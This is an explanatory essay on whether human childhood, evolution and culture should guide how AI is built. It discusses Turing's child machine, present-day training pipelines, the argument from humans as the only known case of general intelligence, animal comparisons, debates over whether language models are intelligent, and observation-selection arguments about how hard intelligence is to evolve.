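# Is Human Cognitive Development a Template for Building AI?

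## What it means to build AI on the human pattern

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what would otherwise take a human mind. Since the field took shape in the 1950s, many of its researchers have used human beings as their guide, because people are the only undisputed case of general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) trace this ambition from Alan Turing's 1950 work, through the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented in 1961 as a program that simulates human thought, to Nils Nilsson's aim of building machines that can do every job people are paid to do. The ambition has always had opponents, and Dietrich and colleagues are among them.

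A template is a known case that a designer uses as a guide. For about 75 years, researchers have disagreed about how closely AI should follow the human template, and in particular whether it should follow cognitive development, the growth of a person's mental abilities from birth to adulthood. A designer could also borrow from the human mind's evolutionary past or its anatomy.

### Three processes behind an adult mind

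Evolution, development and culture all go into an adult mind. They run at different speeds and store their results in different places.

Evolution acts on genes over many generations and gives each person the brain they have at birth. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no animal begins life with a randomly wired nervous system. It inherits a layout typical of its species and a timetable for how that layout grows. Connections between nerve cells multiply, and many then disappear. Some abilities are easy to acquire only during a limited window called the critical period. Human infants start out short-sighted, and their muscles tend to move in groups, so their first problems of seeing and moving are simpler than later ones. Innate structure means the knowledge, biases and drives present before learning begins, which in a machine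 are whatever the designer builds in.

Development takes place within one lifetime, and much early learning comes from watching and listening. At six months infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their sensitivity to monkey faces. Between six and twelve months they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. Infants also show surprise at events that look physically impossible, which many psychologists take as a sign of a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene or situation will change, often as a result of actions. Other learning comes from doing. Children roll and crawl before they walk, rather than starting by imitating how adults move. A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's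 instructions, or stop and imagine what the toy could do. Dupoux and colleagues emphasise that the child switches between these ways of learning without an engineer arranging it.

Computer scientists describe evolution and development as two nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, slowly shapes a learner, and the inner loop, development, is the learning it does in its lifetime. In a simplified version of Dupoux and colleagues' notation, φ is the information in the genome, which determines the brain's state at birth, A₀. Experience then changes the brain step by step to A₁, A₂ and so on, up to A_K at the end of life. Selection changes φ according to a measure of how the whole life went, L(A₀, …, A_K), so an entire lifetime is a single trial in the outer loop.

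What a person learns mostly does not pass into the genes, but learning and evolution still affect each other. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) explains that learning helps decide who survives and reproduces, so selection favours starting states from which learning goes well. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (2025) makes the related proposal that cognitive evolution mainly tunes the mechanisms of learning rather than adding finished abilities. On this view, small changes in how memory groups items into chunks might explain an ability as large as the human gift for long sequences. The proposal is a theoretical framework and not a settled finding.

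Researchers usually model the growth of culture as a cycle in which individuals invent things and others copy them. Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024) start from this model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*. Copying lets knowledge accumulate, so a schoolchild can learn written numerals and long division in a few years, though almost no one would invent them unaided. Language carries most of this knowledge and is also part of it. Anyone who learns a language also learns a large set of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out, which is a central point of *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025). So most of what an educated adult knows was learned from other people rather than inherited genetically or discovered alone.

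### Turing's child machine

The idea of building a mind by giving it a childhood is as old as the field of AI. Turing (1950) set it out in the last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought a machine might need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play well, which he reckoned was roughly half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work, so he looked for a quicker method.

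Turing asked how an adult mind gets to be the way it is, and named three components: the initial state of the mind at birth, the education it receives, and other experience that does not count as education. A programmer could therefore write a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's, and teach it. This program, the child machine, would start simple and grow into an adult mind through education. Turing supposed that the child's brain resembles a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If so, the program would be short. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

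Turing's components match the processes already described fairly well. The initial state comes from evolution, education is culture passed on by a teacher, and other experience is what children pick up for themselves. But Turing divided the work into only two parts, the child programme and the education process, and left out experience outside lessons.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. In present-day terms, the machine's learning is the inner loop and the experimenter's redesign is the outer loop. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because mutation is random, while an experimenter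 who can trace the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it.

Turing proposed that a reward should make the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to it, and a punishment less likely. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he wrote that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he argued, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The machine would therefore need other, "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

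Turing left several questions open. The child machine might be as simple as possible, or it might have a complete system of logical inference built in. Training might begin with something abstract such as chess, or the machine might be given good sense organs and taught English by a teacher who points at things and names them. Turing wanted researchers to try both approaches. He thought a body was unnecessary, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some kind of two-way communication. He expected teachers to know little about what went on inside their pupils. He admitted at the outset that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

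Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, adds that Turing drew inspiration from the natural development of the human cortex, which runs on little energy, and contrasts Turing's child machines with the language models that now pass for human in conversation. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, build on Turing's child-machine proposal in a scheme to teach AI ethical rules during its development, but state that modern AI need not imitate children literally.

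### Four uses of the human case

The human template can be used in four different ways. Turing's paper includes two of them, since it measures machines against people and also borrows a method from childhood.

An existence proof is a single real case that shows something is possible, without showing how to make it or that there is no other way. Humans are an existence proof that a physical object can have general intelligence. Researchers also appeal to the human example in narrower debates. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) note that humans are the only class of examples we have for aligning a generally intelligent organism, though they caution against treating AI training too much like raising a person. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, goes further and argues that growth from infancy is the only route to human-level intelligence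 known to work.

Developers can also imitate the sequence of steps that produced human intelligence. The child machine is one example. Another is the main proposal of Aydin and colleagues, who want developers to rewrite a language model's training text as the experience of a single "I", arrange it from simple to complex, and include values from the start. Dupoux and colleagues favor a looser imitation, in which AI takes inspiration from natural intelligence without having to replicate it strictly.

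A designer who treats the brain as a mechanism to copy is interested in its working parts, not their history. Artificial neural networks copy those parts loosely. Dietrich and colleagues note that the networks that became popular in the 1980s drew on a simplified neuron Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, not on the neuroscience of the time. They also see no convincing evidence that brains learn by backpropagation, the error-correcting procedure used to train the networks, though they cite work suggesting that some theories of the brain allow for an approximation of it.

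Lastly, people can serve as a standard to measure machines against, as in the imitation game. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, Google's language model, with classic experiments from child psychology to see whether its abilities followed the human order of development. Tests can compare learning as well as performance. Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting the attempts that a person and a machine each need to master a new video game, or the hours of speech each needs to acquire a language. These tests compare sample efficiency, which is how much a learner achieves from a given amount of data.

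The uses are independent of one another. A machine could reach the human standard through a mechanism quite unlike a brain, and an exact copy of an adult's brain would not need a childhood. None of the uses implies that the human route is the only one, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Evolution most often serves as an existence proof, since it has produced general intelligence at least once without a designer. Programmers can also imitate the process by generating many learners, testing them and varying the best. Childhood is mainly a process to imitate, but it also provides standards for comparison, because psychologists know roughly what children can do at each age. Whole brain emulation, the fullest form of copying the brain as a mechanism, aims for a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to behave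 as that brain does. It would probably start from a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections.

Cognitive augmentation fits less neatly because it raises the abilities of existing human minds, through tools, biology or direct links to computers, rather than building new ones. Dietrich and colleagues favour a goal of this kind. They argue that people already think with notes, instruments and colleagues, and that AI should strengthen this combination by making up for human weaknesses. Designers would then use human cognition mainly as a standard for identifying where people fall short.

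### How developers make a leading AI system today

Most leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training changes the weights whenever the output is wrong, so the programmer never writes the rules the network ends up following. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces. The units are called "neurons", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they only loosely resemble brain cells.

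Building a model begins with data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts and captions. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous playback. The text includes web pages, reference works, computer code, material that professionals wrote for training, and synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models.

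The next stage, pre-training, uses self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts missing or future parts of its own input without human labels. For text, the input is the passage so far and the target is the next token. The network f, with weights θ, makes a prediction from the input, and a loss function L measures how far that prediction is from the target. Training searches for the weights that minimise the average of L(f_θ(input), target) over the whole collection of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Aydin and colleagues observe that developers usually shuffle the text at random, so a model may be trained on advanced physics before simple arithmetic. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant.

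Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives reward and adjusts to gain more of it. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check on whether the answer is right. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and much of the recent progress has come from this and from giving models more computation when they are used. Other companies describe the same sequence. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) records that Claude Opus 5.5 went through pre-training on large, diverse datasets and then "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant with the values the company had set down. Turing would have recognised the rewards, but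 the model receives them after it has already learned language from text. This avoids the problem he raised with "Casabianca", that rewards would have to teach everything.

A neural network usually starts from random weights, while a child starts with an evolved brain. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that the AI research community plays the role of evolution by publishing, comparing and revising designs. Specialists also choose a network's training data and set the order of its training stages, whereas a child observes, acts, asks questions and imagines in a single morning. A child also learns to speak from a small fraction of the language used to train a model. The two are most alike in learning from culture, since a model's training text is largely a written record of it.

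A model's weights mostly stay fixed after release. Users can steer the model with instructions, and developers can connect it to databases or update it, but Dupoux and colleagues hold that the deployed model itself learns essentially nothing from its work. Researchers are experimenting with models that adapt during use, which Dupoux and colleagues regard as minor variations on a rigid system compared with children, who learn an entire language during their equivalent of deployment.

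## The argument from the only known case

Supporters of the human template argue that only one kind of system has become generally intelligent. If there were many, designers could copy whichever was easiest, and the differences between a child and a language model would matter less to them. Tenenbaum, Saxe and Schulz (2022) presented an MIT research programme on this basis in *Developing Intelligence Mission*, where Tenenbaum said that the known universe contains exactly one learning system that grows reliably, reproducibly and safely into full human intelligence from a much simpler start. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in November 2025 that he repeated the point at a later MIT symposium, where he identified the system as the human child and said that understanding it would give AI researchers "a roadmap". In *Community Perspective*, an interview for the research initiative AI2050,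 he adds that human minds are the only system that develops full human intelligence "just under normal growth processes".

Other people also say there is only one case but mean something different by it. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues call the human brain "the only existing proof" that human-level general intelligence is possible. *Evolution*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki of arguments about AI risk, gives the only example as the evolution of hominids, the family of humans and their closest relatives. The fact that humans are the only case does not help a designer choose among copying a child's growth, an adult's brain and the history of a species.

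Tenenbaum's wording also makes his claim easier to defend than it first appears, because only humans grow into full human intelligence, much as only acorns grow into oaks. To guide AI research, the claim has to be about general intelligence, and then an animal or a machine could in principle be a counterexample.

### What "sapient technology" could mean

A broader version of the claim is that human intelligence is the only known case of sapient technology, where "sapient" means able to reason, understand and judge. Taken literally, this is false, because "technology" normally means something that people make for a purpose, and nobody designed the human brain. If "technology" just means "physical system", the claim is reasonable but adds nothing to the existence proof.

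The claim makes more sense if "technology" includes any repeatable procedure that gives a dependable result. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was, and parents raise intelligent adults without knowing how a brain learns. Tenenbaum's words "reliably" and "reproducibly" fit this reading, since an engineer might use them to describe a manufacturing process. Human development has happened billions of times, in very different homes, languages and climates, and it nearly always produces someone who can talk, make plans and learn a trade.

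But every one of those runs began with a human embryo. Parents can repeat the process without knowing how genes specify a newborn's brain, because the embryo already contains the instructions. An engineer has to supply the starting state some other way. Tenenbaum accepts that this is a large part of the problem. He thinks researchers have so far failed to build Turing's child machine partly because they shared Turing's picture of the infant mind as a nearly empty notebook, when infants in fact start with a good deal built in.

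The technology could also be culture, since people did invent writing, numerals and schools. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) connect human achievement to the enormous communities of knowledge that language made possible, and stress the written word. On this reading, human intelligence is partly a human invention. A designer who accepted this might focus less on infancy and more on what adults have written.

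### From "it happened once" to "build it this way"

Set out in full, the argument for using childhood as a template has seven steps.

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. Therefore a physical system can have general intelligence.
3. Humans acquire their intelligence by growing up, and the process rarely fails.
4. No other process has produced general intelligence.
5. Therefore a machine that went through the same process, in the respects that matter, would become generally intelligent.
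6. Therefore copying the process is the most promising way to build such a machine.
7. Therefore developers should build AI this way.

The inference from step 1 to step 2 is the existence proof, and it is valid. Some researchers dispute step 1. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that human cognition, like the human body, evolved to solve specific problems in specific environments and is highly specialised. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. People can find nearly the best route by eye when there are few points, but with very many they often do no better than random search. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) adds that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, so they cannot show which abilities people lack. These criticisms do not refute step 2, provided that "general" means about as general as a human being.

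Step 5 is close to true by definition. If a machine reproduced everything in human development that matters for intelligence, it would be intelligent. The difficulty is working out what matters, which the step doesn't specify.

Step 6 compares human development with the alternatives, so it requires information about both. Hassabis and colleagues address the alternatives in their argument for studying the brain. They hold that the space of possible designs is vast and that very few would work, which makes a known success valuable. If one design in a billion works, a blind search would take about a billion attempts on average. A search near the human design would take far fewer, as long as other working designs lie close to it. If one design in ten works, developers hardly need a guide. The human case is compatible with either figure, so it can't by itself show that working designs are rare.

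Developers may also do better with a method they can measure and adjust than with a proven one that nobody can yet describe in enough detail to program. Tenenbaum's 2022 conclusion allows for this. He said that the child route may not be the only bet for building general AI but could be the best one, and his promised roadmap depends on first understanding how children learn.

Step 7 adds a judgement about what AI is for. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield argues that learning from "natural general intelligence" would produce more useful and effective systems. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that he does not explain what "useful" means, or for whom. It makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumes the goal is to match what human intelligence can accomplish. Developers who mainly want to cure diseases and developers who want a companion that understands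 people could agree on steps 1 to 6 and still make different choices. Dietrich and colleagues call the standard arguments for replicating human intelligence morally unacceptable.

The seven steps do not include the claim that childhood is the only route. That conclusion would require the premise that no other process can work, whereas step 4 is only the claim that no other process has worked. Similarly, muscle, wind and water were the only known ways to drive a machine before the steam engine.

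### What one case cannot reveal

Humans are the only accepted case of general intelligence, and they have childhoods, bodies, families, sleep and short lives. This case alone cannot show which of these features contribute to general intelligence. To find out, researchers would normally compare cases that have a feature with cases that lack it. *Intelligence Primer* (2020) calls this the "n = 1" problem and adds a second difficulty, that people are studying themselves. It compares people to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who have seen only shadows on a wall and take them for the whole world.

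It helps to ask why humans have a given feature. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces distinctive properties of human thought to the computational problems human minds have to solve. For instance, people die, which limits how much data one person can learn from, so they need to be good at learning from little. The paper concludes that AI systems should share such properties when they face the same constraints. A household robot learning where one family keeps its cups has only a few examples, so a child's way of learning might suit it well. A model that can be trained on most of the internet has much less need to learn that way.

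The same reasoning applies to anatomy. *Mind versus machine* discusses the researchers Fakhar and Astle's warning that duplicating the brain's wiring "risks copying its irrelevant compromises". The brain gives up some functional efficiency to use less energy, and a data centre operates under different constraints. *Mind versus machine* replies that this trade-off may still be the best adaptation for a living creature. That is a good defence of the brain as a product of evolution, but it gives an engineer no reason to accept the same trade-off in a machine.

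### Different materials and different designs

In philosophy, multiple realizability is the idea that different materials or mechanisms can perform the same function. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, though they have almost no parts in common. If intelligence is like timekeeping, a machine could have it without living cells. Supporters of the human template need this to be true, because otherwise nothing they learned from children would carry over to computers. But it also weakens their position, because if intelligence can be produced in two ways, there may well be others.

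The strength of the argument depends on what can vary between intelligent systems. Hassabis and colleagues use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished a system's goal, the procedure it uses to reach that goal, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They want AI researchers to study the brain's goals and procedures and pay less attention to its cells. If only the physical parts can vary, a machine would still have to learn roughly as people do, but if the procedures can vary too, developers could reach the same goal by a method that no child uses.

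There is evidence that procedures, at least, can move from brains to computers. Hassabis and colleagues describe how temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between one prediction and the next instead of waiting for the final reward, grew out of animal conditioning experiments. It later contributed to programs that play backgammon and Go. Recordings from single cells in the mammalian visual cortex inspired parts of image-recognition networks. These successes are good reasons to study brains, but most came from research on animals, and none required a machine to develop as a child does. They would be just as useful if humans were not the only known case of general intelligence.

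Evidence that the procedures can differ is less direct. The MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko has found that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still think logically and plan strategies. In brain scans of healthy people, the language regions show little activity during logic puzzles. Human reasoning therefore seems to rely largely on other parts of the brain. A language model that solves a similar puzzle after training mainly on text probably uses a different procedure, although getting the same result does not prove that it reasons as well as a person in general.

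Aircraft are the usual example of a machine that does not copy nature. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, and early aviators studied them closely. Aeroplanes share the curved wing that gives a bird lift, but they do not flap. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* accepts that aeroplanes fly faster, higher and further than birds and carry far more cargo, but points out that none can dive into water to catch a fish or drop silently from a tree onto a mouse. It argues that people want AI to match human abilities very closely, and that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could do so.

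*A critique of pure learning* and *On the Measure of Intelligence* both describe human intelligence as specialised. That can be a reason to stay close to the brain when building a machine to do what people do, but to look elsewhere when the aim is a machine that can do anything. The case for staying close to the brain is hard to test without specifying how similar the machine's structure has to be. Artificial neural networks resemble brains only loosely, so either side could cite their success as evidence.

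The comparison with flight has another weakness. Engineers could leave out flapping because they had found by experiment that a fixed wing produces lift. No comparable theory explains what produces general intelligence. Until one does, designers who keep or drop some part of the human pattern are guessing whether general intelligence depends on it.

### Crows, octopuses and apes

Other animals provide some of the comparisons that a single case can't. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, octopuses learn to open containers, and young chimpanzees spend years with their mothers learning to use tools. Hackaday's *Why LLMs Are Less Intelligent Than Crows* (2025) lists crows and orcas among the animals that share aspects of human intelligence. None of these species accumulates knowledge over generations on anything like the human scale, so they are at best partial cases.

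Whether other animals count as intelligent depends on the definition. Aeon's *why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* argues that intelligence is a label for a jumble of independent traits that helped human ancestors thrive. Most people would call border collies intelligent and shrimp unintelligent, but they would disagree about birds. If Aeon's argument is right, humans are described as the only case partly because humans chose which traits count.

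Comparing species also helps test whether childhood matters. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik reports that across a wide range of animals, species with longer childhoods tend to have more intelligent and flexible adults. She suggests that a protected childhood lets an animal explore many unlikely possibilities before it has to pursue goals efficiently. This supports a developmental template better than the human case alone because it rests on many species, but it is still a correlation, and a large brain might simply take longer to grow. Octopuses are an exception. They live only a few years, and the young solve problems without parental teaching because the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch.

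Some researchers conclude that AI should be modelled on more than one species. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must move and act in the physical world as skilfully as the living one. The test concentrates on abilities that all animals share after more than 500 million years of evolution, whereas most AI research has concentrated on games and language. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, likewise recommends studying the different ways animals use intelligence to survive. Other animal lineages also provide evidence about how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence.

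### Whether current AI systems are a second case

The claim that nothing else has produced general intelligence was easy to accept in 2017, when Hassabis and colleagues were writing. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the claim was no longer true (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence."

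Chen and colleagues reason that people judge one another's intelligence by what they can do, and should judge machines the same way. According to Johnson's account for UC San Diego, they set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judge that leading language models had already met the lower two. They treat humans as the standard example of general intelligence but regard many human qualities as inessential to it. On this view, a system can count as generally intelligent whether it acquired its abilities through childhood development or machine training.

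Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that a benchmark measures specific abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on one does not entail general intelligence. Better scores since February do not settle the dispute, which is about what the scores mean. When a person passes a medical exam, examiners can assume a great deal of ordinary competence that they never tested, because the candidate grew up as other people do, but they cannot assume the same about a machine with a different history.

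Tenenbaum similarly finds it odd that systems can beat biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein is, and he contrasts this with children, whose knowledge grows from simple things to complex ones. The example is a little unfair, since the programs that predict protein structures are specialised tools, while a general language model can explain what a protein is. But the underlying standard is reasonable. If general intelligence requires knowledge without large, unpredictable gaps, high scores are not enough to establish it.

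Gopnik denies that large models are the kind of thing that could be a second case. She regards them as cultural technologies, which help people use what other people know. *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, a 2025 episode of the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast, groups AI with the printing press. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she criticises the story most people tell about AI, in which it resembles the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise a village soup made from a stone and the villagers contribute the vegetables and meat that make it worth eating. The stone is the learning algorithm, and the ingredients are the books, pictures and web pages that people produced, along with the ratings and instructions they add later. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI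 Can't* (2026) pairs these two stories with a third, about a digital child.

If Gopnik is right, a language model is further evidence of what humans can do, and the human child remains the only known learner of its kind. Her view explains why models are strongest where people have written most. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, makes the same criticism in terms of development. He suggests that language models may be built backwards, because they start from the products of human intelligence and skip the learning a child does before language.

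People also depend on culture, so if borrowed knowledge disqualifies a machine, it seems to disqualify an educated adult too. Gopnik's defenders can answer that people invented that culture, and that children explore and experiment before anyone teaches them. This answer is strong against a model that only imitates text, but weaker against models also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, since these can find solutions no one showed them.

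Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, takes a position between these two. He treats animal intelligence, including human intelligence, as one point or small cloud in a large space of possible minds, and he places AI systems elsewhere in that space because a different process shaped them. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what humans have put on the internet. He considers ghosts intelligent, but they could not exist without the people they imitate. He also suggests, in a remark lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*, that ghosts may turn out to be to animals what planes are to birds.

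This middle position fits the evidence best, because it accounts for both what models can do and where their abilities came from. A model that learned from human writing cannot show that general intelligence would arise without humans, but it can show that an individual learner does not need a body, a family or a childhood to acquire a particular ability, because the model had none of them. Supporters of the child template may reply that everyone who wrote the training text had a childhood. That is true, but in saying so they concede that a developer who has the text does not have to repeat those childhoods. Karpathy himself thinks that developers can and should make their ghosts somewhat more like animals over time.

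## What evolution shows about the feasibility and cost of AI

Language models learn from what people wrote, but the first human minds had no teacher or designer. Natural selection produced them by keeping variations that helped animals survive and reproduce. Several philosophers and engineers have argued that if this undirected process could produce intelligence, people who set out to produce it should be able to as well.

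### The argument from blind evolution

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec discussed animals that evolved intelligence separately from humans. Vertebrates and molluscs both descend from something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, yet both branches contain intelligent species. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and returning to its lair several times, the octopus grips the bowl with three arms and the cork with another, and pulls. Birds are more closely related to humans, but they do some of their most advanced learning with brain areas that mammals lack. Moravec thought these cases should give engineers "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

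Hans Moravec believed that what AI lacked was computing power. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times too weak to match a human brain, and that electronics could close the gap within a decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file marked with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes that power was the main obstacle, arguing that even a billion times more of it would not guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas of the time.

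Computers later passed that mark. Moravec's machine, a PDP-10, took about a microsecond per instruction, and Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world around 2011, was roughly ten billion times faster. That speed did not bring human-level AI, which supports McCarthy's view. But few AI researchers had access to anything close to that much computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, complained that advanced AI and robotics had spent decades on machines with the power of an insect's brain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation AI uses, says that many of modern AI's methods were decades old before researchers had enough computation to make them competitive. So computing power was a large part of what was missing, though Moravec was wrong about how soon it would be enough.

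The philosopher David Chalmers turned the evolutionary argument into premises and a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it, there will be AI before long.

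Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He supports the second premise by arguing that people have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to do the same job much faster. He considers the objections that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or "an enormous amount of luck". In response, he rewrites both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks luck played a huge part must then reject the first premise instead of the second.

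The rewording makes the argument clearer, but it also adds to the first premise the claim that human intelligence evolved without extraordinary luck. Biologists know that human intelligence evolved, but the fact that people exist may not settle whether that took extraordinary luck.

### Why people would find intelligence on their planet either way

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe two possible worlds. In one, simple nervous systems can improve by small steps to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce an intelligent species. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

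An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If intelligence evolves easily, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. If intelligence is hard to evolve, there will be hardly any civilisations, but each will find the same thing, since nobody is on the other planets to notice the failure. Our observation that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore certain in both cases and does not favour either. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations come only from places where observers exist.

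Other products of evolution do not raise the same problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so they can sensibly infer that it is not. The parallel inference about intelligence is suspect, because no one would exist to notice its absence on a planet where it had failed to evolve.

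The objection applies whether or not engineers mean to imitate evolution. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not very difficult, so engineers will solve it somehow. The second is that engineers could run an evolutionary search on fast computers until it produces intelligence. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. If it evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, its evolution on Earth is weak evidence about the difficulty of the problem, and a programmer who reran the history of one planet should expect to end up without an intelligent species.

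### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom consider the two leading approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers exist.

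A thought experiment shows how they differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this wakes up in one of the rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely. If the person then learns that the room number is 10 or below, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone has such a number after heads and only 1% have one after tails. For someone who also accepts SIA, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it would create a hundred times as many people. Learning the low room number then makes heads and tails equally likely.

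SSA supports the objection when applied to planets. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members live where intelligence evolved, however rare such places are. SIA has the opposite effect. The easy world contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by that factor. Even if all the biological evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, SIA would still leave the easy world ahead by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶.

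Even under SIA, intelligence can't be too easy to evolve. If it usually appeared soon after life did, few civilisations would have more than four billion years of history behind them, as ours does, and older ones might have settled the Earth before humans evolved. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude (factors of ten) rarer than once per solar system, but it rules out the extreme rarity that would undermine the evolutionary argument.

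An objection to SIA is that it supports this conclusion with almost no evidence from biology. It also leads to extreme conclusions on other questions. Under SIA, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one, and a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation can become near-certainty. Some philosophers accept these results. For everyone else, the argument depends on evidence from the record of life on Earth beyond the fact that humans evolved.

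### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find at least one intelligent species in their planet's past, along with whatever that species needed on the way, but not that any of these arose twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, can therefore show that a step toward intelligence was not extremely unlikely.

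Shulman and Bostrom point out that complex learning, memory and tool use evolved in octopuses as well as in the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Similar abilities appeared in crows and elephants, whose last common ancestors with humans lived about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is therefore unlikely to need a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident. Ruling out one way that intelligence could be hard to evolve should lower a person's confidence that it is hard, because that confidence is the sum of their confidence in each particular way.

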